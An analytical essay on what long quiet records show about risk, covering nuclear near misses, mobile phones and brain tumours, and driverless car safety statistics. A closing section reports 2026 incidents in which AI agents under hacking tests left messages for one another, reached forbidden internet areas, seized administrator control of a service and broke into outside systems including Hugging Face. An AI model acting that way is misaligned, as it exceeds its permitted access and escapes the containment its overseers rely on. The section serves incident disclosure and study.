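The absence of nuclear war so far is good evidence against the gloomiest forecasts. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow declared it certain that, if the arms race continued, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. But this absence is only twice as likely under an annual risk of 0.1% as under an annual risk of 1%. The difference between those risks matters because a 1% annual risk adds up to a 63% chance of war within a century, compared with about 10% for a 0.1% risk.

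Observer selection does little to weaken this evidence. A large nuclear war could kill billions of people, many through famine, but some would probably survive to remember it. Suppose the risk of such a war is 5% a year and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving each one. The correction that Ćirković and his colleagues recommend then raises the chance that survivors would look back on 77 years without such a war from 1.9% to 2.8%, so an annual risk of 5% remains hard to believe.

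A defender of the shadow could argue for a larger correction, based on each person's chance of surviving rather than humanity's. If that chance were 40%, the figure would rise to 20%, and the peace would be much weaker evidence. But the example of the two guns counts directly against this correction. Players who survive a round have learned something about the gun, and people who have lived through decades in which a war could have killed them have likewise learned something about the risk of war.

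### How close the crises came

The years without a nuclear war included many false alarms and crises, which are near misses if they could have led to one. In November 1979, test data in the live warning system caused screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, to show a large Soviet missile attack. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles.

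NORAD's officers checked the satellites and radars directly and established within minutes that there were no missiles, so a barrier meant to stop a mistaken launch worked. Petrov had less evidence, and another officer might have reported the warning as real. But he did not control any weapons, and his superiors might well have waited for radar to confirm the attack.

People involved in the same crisis could disagree about its risk by a factor of thirty or more. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later thought the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as large as 1 in 100. The peaceful outcome hardly helps to choose between these estimates, because it had a 67% chance if the risk was one in three and a 99% chance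 if it was 1 in 100, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

A longer list of incidents is more informative. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from the London research institute Chatham House, describes 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. If each had carried a one in three chance of war, the chance of escaping all of them would have been about 0.5%, so they were almost certainly not all as dangerous as Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis was. The chance would have been 25% if each had carried a 10% risk of war, and 88% if each had carried a 1% risk, so the absence of nuclear war is compatible with both. With one such incident about every three years, those risks amount to about 3% and 0.3% a year.

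Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, argued for the lower end in *On the Brink – Really?* (2017). He reviewed 37 alleged crises and technical incidents since 1945 and found that hardly any had come close to nuclear use. He credited human caution and the procedures that guard the weapons, not luck. His case is persuasive for many of the technical alarms, since leaders on both sides had strong reasons to wait for confirmation, but weaker for a crisis like Cuba, where junior officers held nuclear weapons and their leaders could not reach them quickly.

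On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, later said that the exhausted captain had ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and that other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, had calmed him down. Other Soviet submariners doubt that the captain gave the order.

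Orlov's account became widely known in the West only in 2002. An American counting near misses in 1990 would have left this one out. Historians still have little access to the nuclear records of China, India, Pakistan or North Korea, so the true number of incidents is probably higher than the number in published lists. Finding more of them would not by itself mean that the yearly risk was higher, because the world survived those as well.

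## Mobile phones and brain tumours: a quiet record that does support safety

A mobile phone held to the ear sends radio waves into the head, and since the 1990s people have worried that this could cause brain cancer. Most research has focused on glioma, the most common brain cancer in adults, which is usually fatal. In the Nordic countries, about 9 in every 100,000 men aged 40 to 59 develop it each year.

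The worry that mobile phones cause brain tumours is easier to check than most. By 2022 the world had 8.6 billion mobile subscriptions, more than one per person. The Nordic countries have registered nearly every brain tumour since the 1950s, so researchers know how common glioma was before anyone had a mobile phone. Almost everyone there is now exposed, which was also the difficulty with lead, but researchers can compare them with the same population before the 1990s.

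### What patients remembered

The suspicion comes mainly from case-control studies, which ask people with a disease and similar people without it about their past. The largest, INTERPHONE, compared 2,708 glioma patients with 2,972 people without glioma across 13 countries. *Time trends in mobile phone use and glioma incidence among males* (Deltour, Poulsen and colleagues, 2022) reviews its puzzling results. Phone users had 19% lower odds of glioma than other people, but the tenth of users with the most call time had 40% higher odds. They had spent at least 1,640 hours on calls, equivalent to half an hour a day for nine years.

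The lower odds of brain cancer among phone users probably arose because healthy people without a phone were less willing to join a study about phones. Hardly anyone thinks that phones protect against brain cancer. If phones had no effect, and healthy phone users were 1.2 times as likely as healthy non-users to agree to an interview, the study would have found about 17% lower odds among users.

Faulty memory could explain the 40% increase. When researchers compared people's answers with phone companies' records, heavy users tended to overestimate their calls and light users to underestimate them. Patients also overestimated more often than healthy people did, which would put too many patients in the top group, though nobody has proved that this accounts for the whole increase.

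Lennart Hardell's group in Sweden reported a more general risk. In their pooled data on 1,498 patients, people who had used a mobile phone for more than a year had 1.3 times the usual odds of glioma. A small French study found almost three times the usual odds among the heaviest phone users.

In May 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified radio-frequency fields as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (IARC, 2011), mainly because of INTERPHONE and the Swedish work. According to *International and National Expert Group Evaluations*, the agency's 30 experts judged the animal evidence "limited" and the evidence for a mechanism "weak". The classification describes how strong the evidence of a hazard is, not how many people might be harmed.

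### Predicting the tumours

If one of these reported risks is real, it must add a predictable number of tumours to the national total:

expected rate = rate before phones × (1 + s × (RR − 1))

If phone users have 1.5 times the glioma risk of non-users, and 80% of people have used a phone for at least as long as the tumour takes to appear, the glioma rate rises by 40%. Nordic men aged 40 to 59 have about 280 gliomas a year, so their count would reach about 390. Chance moves a count of that size by about 17 in either direction, so the rise would be obvious. If the tumours take so long to appear that only 10% of people have used a phone for long enough, the rate rises by 5%, or 14 cases, which is too few to detect in one year's count.

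Little, Rajaraman and colleagues (2012), in *Mobile phone use and glioma risk*, made this comparison for the United States using 24,813 gliomas that 12 cancer registries recorded in white, non-Hispanic adults between 1992 and 2008. Mobile phone use went from rare to nearly universal in those years, while glioma rates stayed flat. The rates below are for the study's reference group, men aged 60 to 64 in Los Angeles.

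| Source of the assumed risk | Gliomas per 100,000 in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Hardell's group | 25.5 predicted |
| INTERPHONE, as reported | 16.5 predicted |
| INTERPHONE, ignoring the apparent protection | 18.2 predicted |
| Registries | 17.7 observed |

If Hardell's Swedish risk estimates were right, the glioma rate would have been 44% higher than the one observed. The registries recorded about 1,460 of these gliomas a year, so the chance error in comparing 2008 with the years before widespread phone use is about 3%. A 44% rise would have been about fifteen times that error and would almost certainly have been detected. The last version of INTERPHONE's risks implies a rise of only 3%, which a conventional test would have had about a one in six chance of detecting. The flat record is therefore overwhelming evidence against Hardell's estimates but very weak evidence against INTERPHONE's.

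The Nordic countries took up mobile phones early, and Deltour's group has tested their records twice. Each time the researchers assumed a relative risk and a delay, estimated from surveys how many people had used phones for that long, and compared the expected tumours with the registries. The first test, *Mobile phone use and incidence of glioma in the Nordic countries 1979-2008* (2012), ended with 2008. The second added eight years and covered 18,232 gliomas in men aged 40 to 69. For men aged 40 to 59, these were roughly the smallest relative risks that the two tests could rule out:

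| Delay before tumours appear | Data to 2008 | Data to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| 10 years | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 15 years | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 years | none | 1.5 |

With the extra years, Deltour and colleagues could also test INTERPHONE's result for heavy users. By 2016 between a third and a half of these men had probably spent 1,640 hours on calls, so a 40% increase in heavy users' risk would have been visible, and the researchers could rule out even a 30% increase. But the registries are still consistent with a 40% increase among heavy users if only calls made before 2003, when phones generally transmitted at higher power, were dangerous.

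The data set looser limits on any possible harm for men in their sixties, because their glioma rate rose by 0.6% a year. That rise began well before mobile phones, and better scanning and registration probably explain much of it. The researchers estimate that only 12% of these men were heavy users in 2016, so the group with less exposure had the faster rise.

Phones could have raised the risk of glioma while total incidence stayed flat if some other cause of glioma had declined at the same time and by the same amount. In *Nutzung von Mobiltelefonen und Verlauf der Gliom-Inzidenz seit 1979*, Deltour and Schüz (2022) consider this unlikely, since nobody has found a protective factor that spread through the population as phones did.

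More recent American data are consistent with this. In *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use*, Zhang and Muscat (2025) found that the rate of malignant brain tumours in adolescents and adults fell by 0.6% a year between 2000 and 2021. In *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme*, Elwood and Karipidis (2026) argue that New Zealand's records exclude even a 15% increase among all users after a 20-year delay. That seems too strong, because the Nordic countries have several times as many people and their records could exclude only a 50% increase at that delay.

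### Studies that did not rely on patients' memories

Cohort studies avoid recall bias by recording phone use before anyone falls ill. The Danish cohort study compared people who had taken out a private mobile subscription by 1995 with the rest of the adult population. Among men who had subscribed for ten years or more, the relative risk of glioma was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.26).

That result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had to count people with company phones as non-users, and some subscribers rarely used the phone themselves. Suppose a third of the subscribers were not users, and a fifth of the comparison group were. The study would then rule out a true doubling of risk, which would appear as a 39% increase, but not a true increase of 50%, which would appear as 21%.

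In Britain, the Million Women Study surveyed about 792,000 women on their mobile phone use. Those who had used a phone for at least ten years had a relative risk of 0.89, with a confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.02. This is strong evidence against even a small effect of ordinary use. But the women were born between 1935 and 1950, and probably few of them made long calls every day.

COSMOS was designed to study heavier use. It followed 264,574 people in five European countries and used phone companies' records to correct their own reports of phone use. In 2024, it reported 149 cases of glioma over about seven years of follow-up. The relative risk for the 10% of participants with the most call time was 1.07, but the confidence interval ran from 0.62 to 1.86, so COSMOS alone could not rule out the 40% increase in risk reported by INTERPHONE.

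The WHO commissioned a review of all this work, published in 2024. Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, in *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, included 63 articles and put the relative risk of glioma from mobile phone use at 1.01, with a confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.13. Risk did not increase with years of use or hours of calls. They had "moderate" certainty that phones do not raise the risk, the highest grade observational studies normally receive under the review's rating system.

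They also checked the other studies against the registries. A relative risk above 1.5 after ten years was inconsistent with national tumour rates, so they removed the five studies that reported one, and the estimate for long-term users was then 0.95. This is a reasonable way to identify biased studies, but it means the 0.95 estimate is not independent of the registries. The estimate of 1.01 is still independent of them because it includes the Swedish results.

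Children could be more vulnerable than adults. MOBI-Kids, a case-control study in 14 countries, compared 899 young people who had brain tumours with 1,910 who did not, and found no increased risk. *Childhood brain tumours and use of mobile phones* (Aydin, Feychting and colleagues, 2012) checks an earlier study of children against registry data, and argues that a notable increase in risk would not fit the fairly stable rates of brain tumours.

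### Rises inside a flat total

Some kinds of brain tumour have become more common. *Trends in Intracranial Glioma Incidence and Mortality in the United States, 1975-2018* reports that glioma as a whole declined from 1987, while glioblastoma, its deadliest common form, increased. Researchers in England found a rise in glioblastoma between 1995 and 2015, and in *Authors' Comment on “Brain Tumours”* they called for research into the cause but did not blame any particular one.

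Better diagnosis can produce this pattern, because doctors now give a specific name to tumours they once recorded vaguely. In the American data that Little's team used, gliomas with a poorly specified location became rarer as those with a specified one became more common. Gliomas of the temporal lobe, the part of the brain nearest the ear, increased by 0.7% a year, but no faster after 1996 than before.

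Glioblastoma is also common enough that a large increase in it would show up in the overall glioma rate. It makes up about half of American gliomas, so a 40% increase in it would raise the total by about 20%. If a type that made up 1% of gliomas doubled, the total would rise by only 1%. To detect an increase in a rare type, researchers would have to examine its own rate, and changes in diagnosis make such rates hard to interpret.

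*Increasing Rates of Brain Tumours in the Swedish National Inpatient Register* objects that registry trends contain no information about each patient's phone use and are therefore less valuable than case-control studies. This is a good objection to using registries to find the cause of a small change, but a much weaker one to using them to test whether a 44% rise occurred.

### The rats

The strongest evidence against safety comes from animals. The US National Toxicology Program (NTP) exposed rats' whole bodies to phone radiation for two years. NTP's *Cell Phone Radio Frequency Radiation* reports "clear evidence" linking the radiation to malignant schwannoma, a rare tumour, in the hearts of male rats, and "some evidence" linking it to glioma. Heart tumours developed in 5–6% of the male rats at the highest dose, which the programme describes as four times the maximum human exposure. The results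 in female rats and in mice were unclear.

The exposed males also lived longer than the unexposed ones, apparently because they had less kidney disease, so they had more time to develop tumours. According to *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026), by Australia's radiation safety agency, ARPANSA, 50–62% of the exposed males survived to the end of the study, compared with 28% of the controls.

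A second WHO-commissioned review took the animal results more seriously. In *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, Mevissen and colleagues (2025) examined 52 studies and concluded with "high" certainty that the radiation increases glioma and heart schwannoma in male rats. They also warned that applying this to people is "particularly complex". Karipidis and others replied that the review relied too heavily on a few positive experiments. Mevissen's group rejects that criticism in *Methodologically solid and analytically rigorous*.

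Japan and Korea then ran two coordinated experiments, published in January 2026, each with 70 exposed male rats and 70 sham-exposed ones. Neither found a significant increase in tumours, and ARPANSA treats them as further evidence that the radiation does not cause cancer in animals. But each experiment was too small to have much chance of detecting an increase. If the exposure gave heart tumours to 5% of rats, about the rate at the American study's highest dose, compared with 0.7% of unexposed rats, a study of this size would have about a one in ten chance of a significant result, and the two combined about four in ten.

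In the combined results, the exposed rats had three heart tumours and two gliomas, and the sham-exposed rats had one of each. Germany's radiation protection office concludes in KEMF's *Spotlight on “The international collaborative animal study”* (2026) that the American findings cannot be fully excluded on these numbers, which is the better reading. Although the replication was a controlled experiment, it is much weaker evidence of safety than the glioma registries because it was much less likely to detect the harm.

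The rat findings are a reason to keep looking, but they do not invalidate the human data. If phones cause glioma in people, the effect must be small, rare or slow enough to be consistent with cancer registry data. Melnick, Moskowitz and their co-authors correctly argue in *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) that the WHO reviews cannot be used as proof that phones are safe, but no study could provide such proof.

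The agency that made the 2011 classification has not revised it. Its advisers have given a new evaluation high priority, but Microwave News, a newsletter on radiation from phones and power lines, does not expect one before late 2027.

### Small effects, late effects and physics

All of these studies would probably have missed a 5% increase in glioma among all users. Among middle-aged Nordic men, that increase would mean one extra case a year for every 220,000 men. The same increase in risk across a billion people would mean about 4,600 extra cases a year, which is a serious number of deaths but a tiny risk to any one person.

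A very long delay between exposure and tumour is harder to rule out. If gliomas from phones took as long to appear as mesothelioma, about 40 years on average, most cases would not have appeared yet. Some tumours would normally appear early, as they did at Wittenoom, and brain tumours caused by X-rays and similar radiation can appear within five years. But nobody knows how phone radiation would cause cancer, so nobody can calculate how long the tumours would take to appear. Deltour and Schüz accept that someone can nearly always devise a pattern of risk that fits the data.

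Physics mostly determines how seriously to take such patterns. X-rays can damage DNA directly by knocking electrons out of atoms, but radio waves carry far too little energy to do this. Their only well-established effect on the body at high levels is heating, which exposure limits keep small. Researchers have spent decades looking for another way radio waves might cause cancer. Karipidis and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 225 experiments on cells, in which genetic damage did not increase with the dose and the better experiments found smaller effects.

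Tumour registries had little chance of revealing a very small or very late effect by now, so the absence of an observed rise in tumours is only weak evidence against one. Any confidence that there is no such effect has to come from the physics of radio waves. There was no comparable reason for confidence about asbestos, because people already knew that the dust destroyed lungs when they began to ask whether it also caused cancer.

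The record also applies better to today's phones than to some future ones. Phones generally transmit at lower power on 3G and 4G than on earlier networks, and people now spend less time holding them to the ear, so the brain's exposure was probably higher in the years already studied. Some 5G networks use much higher frequencies, which barely penetrate beyond the skin. Glioma registries are therefore unlikely to reveal any harm from these frequencies, and a search for it would have to start with the skin.

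## Driverless cars: how many safe miles are enough

A car crash is visible at once, so latency hardly matters in judging whether driverless cars are safe. How far the cars have driven matters more, as does whether their future driving will be like their past driving. Researchers can also compare driverless cars with human drivers, whose crashes American officials have counted for decades. Researchers studying lead had no such comparison group.

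### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the human one if it drove this far without a death:

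3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do it.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer, because there have to be deaths to count. A count of x random events typically varies by about √x, so the relative error is 1/√x. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence:

1.96 ÷ √x = 0.2, so x ≈ 96 deaths

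At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. Small improvements are even harder to demonstrate. If driverless cars were 20% safer than people, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, and if they were 5% safer, 215 billion. But if a fleet's death rate were 80% below the human one, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that the fleet is at least as safe as people.

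Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to match the human rate.

### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. Its published safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The ranges below do not include uncertainty in the figures for human drivers, and the single death in the last row is hypothetical.

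| Outcome | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 79% to 85% lower |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 85% to 99% lower |
| Deaths, at the 2013 national rate | about 3 | 1 (supposed) | 99% lower to 88% higher |

Waymo has driven enough miles to compare injury rates but too few to compare death rates, so it does not report fatal crashes separately. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit several cars waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. If this death counts too, the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's cars match human drivers on deaths rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

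The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. Many deaths involve speeding or alcohol, and Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit and have no human driver who could be drunk. But deaths may not fall along with serious injuries if the computer makes rare mistakes that are unusually deadly.

### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo's researchers take police-reported crashes and estimated mileage from the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense city districts have more crashes per mile.

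They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second figure is the right one to compare with a single company's fleet, because the first would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

The most debatable step is a correction for unreported crashes. The US road safety agency estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without the correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and that comparison uses no correction. The absence of a driver, and sometimes of passengers, could lower a robotaxi's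 injury rate but not its airbag rate, because the airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. *Driving to Safety* puts alcohol's share of fatal crashes at 41%. If none of those crashes would have happened without alcohol, a regulator who wanted driverless cars to match sober drivers would have to raise the required distance without a death to about 465 million miles. There is better evidence on the age of the car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for the whole driving population and 90% lower than for recent cars with modern safety aids. Waymo worked on this analysis with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it is not independent.

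The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers in July 2026. Companies must report even slight bumps by driverless cars to the federal government, so IIHS researchers read the reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% below the rate of 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive reports for human drivers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the reduction in injury crashes as 81%. The researchers may have judged some crashes too leniently, but they would have had to wrongly exclude about 140 Waymo crashes for its true rate to match the human one.

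The results varied by city. Collision Repair Mag lists reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes. IIHS included crashes without injuries, which explains some of the difference. Waymo's weighting by area may explain more, since it puts the human injury crash rate per mile in San Francisco at more than three times the rate in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but it had driven only 555,000 miles there, and an average driver would have had about two crashes in that distance.

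Even this check depended on Waymo for crash reports and mileage. No other company had published enough mileage for IIHS to calculate a crash rate. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that the current data collection system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

### What Cruise left out

In April 2023 Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, announced that its cars had been in about half as many collisions as human drivers over its first million driverless miles. But an outside comparison, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), found about 60 crashes per million miles for Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco, against 15.5 for human Uber drivers and 14.1 for Waymo. Driverless companies report minor collisions that an Uber driver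 might not, but that cannot explain the gap between Cruise and Waymo.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early accounts to regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company halted driverless operations nationwide. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

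Cruise had driven roughly five million driverless miles with one serious injury. That was not a remarkable number, since by Waymo's benchmark human drivers in San Francisco would have been in about two serious-injury crashes over the same distance. But the crash exposed a specific fault that uneventful miles could not have tested for, which was that the car failed to detect a person trapped under it.

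The omission also weakened the rest of Cruise's record. Suppose a fleet has driven so far that a dangerous design would have caused three serious crashes on average. Such a design would have only a 5% chance of causing none. If the company reports only half of its serious crashes on average, the chance that it reports none rises to 22%. Once regulators know that a company has concealed something, they therefore also have to give less weight to the miles for which it reported no crashes.

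### New software, new cities and freeways

Safe miles are evidence about future driving only if past and future driving are comparable. Waymo's total includes miles driven with many versions of its software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer warns that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the old miles. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, and that dividing the record by version would leave too few crashes for a statistical test.

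Earlier results give Waymo some support. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 80% after 7.1 million miles. The reduction was 79% after 56.7 million miles and 82% after 271.3 million. Waymo drove almost four-fifths of its miles after the second result, so the later software has apparently been no worse on average. This is weaker evidence about the next update, because a single bad update could reach the whole fleet.

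The miles are also not independent trials, because the cars share software. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Two human drivers would have been less likely to make the same mistake.

A safety record from some places may also not apply to new ones. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, an email to a list of safety engineers, Martyn Thomas (2016) pointed out that test miles count only if they are driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human miles they are compared with. Waymo now operates in 15 metropolitan areas, but its published comparison covers only five, none of which gets much snow. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

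Freeways are the clearest case because the 82% reduction applies only to surface streets. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that by June 2026 the company had reported more than a dozen cases of its cars driving into closed freeway work zones. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and issued a recall, and it began gradually resuming the rides in late July.

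On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market.

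Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated". In July, commenting on the IIHS study, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association had argued that people should judge driverless cars on data from millions of miles and not overreact to a single viral video. That is sensible advice for surface streets, where the data exist, but Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The work-zone incursions were also near misses that recurred after an attempted repair, like the seal damage on the Space Shuttle, and California was right not to wait until a car hit a road worker.

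### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers set out the limits of this kind of testing in 1993, long before driverless taxis existed: *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA. The usual target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of testing on one machine.

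Littlewood and Strigini showed how little a clean test reveals to someone who starts with no other knowledge. If every failure rate seems equally likely at first, and a program has run for T hours without failing, then:

chance of t more hours without a failure = T ÷ (T + t)

After 1,000 clean hours there is a 50% chance of another 1,000, but only about a one in a million chance of a billion.

Engineers sometimes write several versions of a program and use the output that a majority of them produce, hoping that a majority will not fail together. Butler and Finelli objected that separately written programs can contain the same mistakes. Multiplying the versions' failure rates to get the chance that they fail together is valid only if they fail independently, and confirming that would take about as much testing as confirming the original claim.

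Driverless cars are an easier case. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers have about one death in 3.7 million hours, a rate about 270 times higher than the aircraft target. Waymo's fleet also drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone. But developers hope to make cars safer than human drivers. Showing that a car is 100 times safer would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, or nearly 140 years at Waymo's recent pace.

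### Combining miles with engineering evidence

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use *conservative Bayesian inference* to combine road miles with what engineers already know about a car before it goes on the road. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, and when there are few or no failures, details of the prior chosen for convenience can determine the answer. The conservative method needs only a partial description of the prior. For example, engineers might say they are 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least reassuring result.

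If there have been no deaths, that worst case is simple. It puts the 90% on a car exactly 100 times safer than people, and the other 10% on one very slightly worse than people. Write θ for the prior confidence, p for the human death rate and ε for a rate 100 times lower. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so:

θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^(n × (p − ε)) = 19

With θ at 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and only have to roughly double. This takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. With θ at 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and it takes 476 million such miles.

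After a single death, an engineer who started with 90% confidence would need about 1.6 billion miles, by the same method, to show that the car was as safe as a human driver. The number is so high because the good car in the worst-case prior then has only one death in a million billion miles, so any death nearly rules out the car being the good one. This seems too strict. If the good car were exactly 100 times safer than a human driver, about 500 million miles would be enough. The calculation also doesn't account for who caused the death.

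It is harder to say where the 90% could come from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple backup systems that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, together with the track record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Driverless cars have little such history. Waymo offers as evidence its simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful because they test deadly situations directly, but they include only situations that human drivers got into. One of Zhao's co-authors accepts in an email, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims "remain hard to prove" even with this method.

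The method can also estimate how many more miles are needed after a software update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. If engineers were certain that the new version was no worse, it would need no further miles. If they were 99% sure, it would need about 19 million, or five weeks of driving at Waymo's recent pace. If they were only 80% sure, it would need about 170 million, or ten months, because the old version's miles cannot rule out a fault introduced by the update. A company that updates its software more often than that has to get most of its confidence in each version from checks made before release.

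## AI incidents of 2026: harm found only when records were searched

When an AI model breaks into a computer system, the only trace may be in logs that nobody reads, whereas a driverless car's crash leaves visible damage. Until July 2026, no major AI company had disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, although at least five such break-ins had happened by the end of May.

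Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can hack, so that they know which safeguards it needs. In a typical test, the model has to find a piece of information hidden on a made-up company's machine. The testers switch off some of the usual safeguards, because these would hide what the model can do, and rely on keeping the model away from real systems to prevent harm. Each run leaves a *transcript*, a record of what the model wrote and did.

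### When the incidents happened and when people found out

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described its first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The dates for Google come from Sabin's *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (2026), and those for OpenAI come from its August technical report.

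| Incidents | When they happened | When the company knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one | January | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic, three | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google, three | May | late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |

Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, while OpenAI took nine days to connect its models with the break-in at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. The incidents occurred over half a year, but the companies learned of nearly all of them within about two weeks. Anthropic began searching because of OpenAI's announcement. Irregular, the outside firm that had run the tests at Anthropic and Google, told the other companies concerned in late July. In a chart of incidents by date of discovery, much of the sharp rise that summer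 would come from people starting to look.

After the first two announcements, *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Google has since confirmed its incidents, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also disclosed a case. The caution still partly applies because these incidents were not independent. Sabin quotes Irregular as confirming that the same security issues were behind Google's incidents and those at other laboratories. The Hugging Face break-in, however, began in OpenAI's own test environment.

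### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

OpenAI had warnings for weeks. OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team saw AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) leaving messages for one another and reaching parts of the internet they were not allowed to use. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.

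On 5 July, after an internal software service failed, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The investigators took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, before the incident-response leaders understood the significance of the agents' messages. Four days later, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

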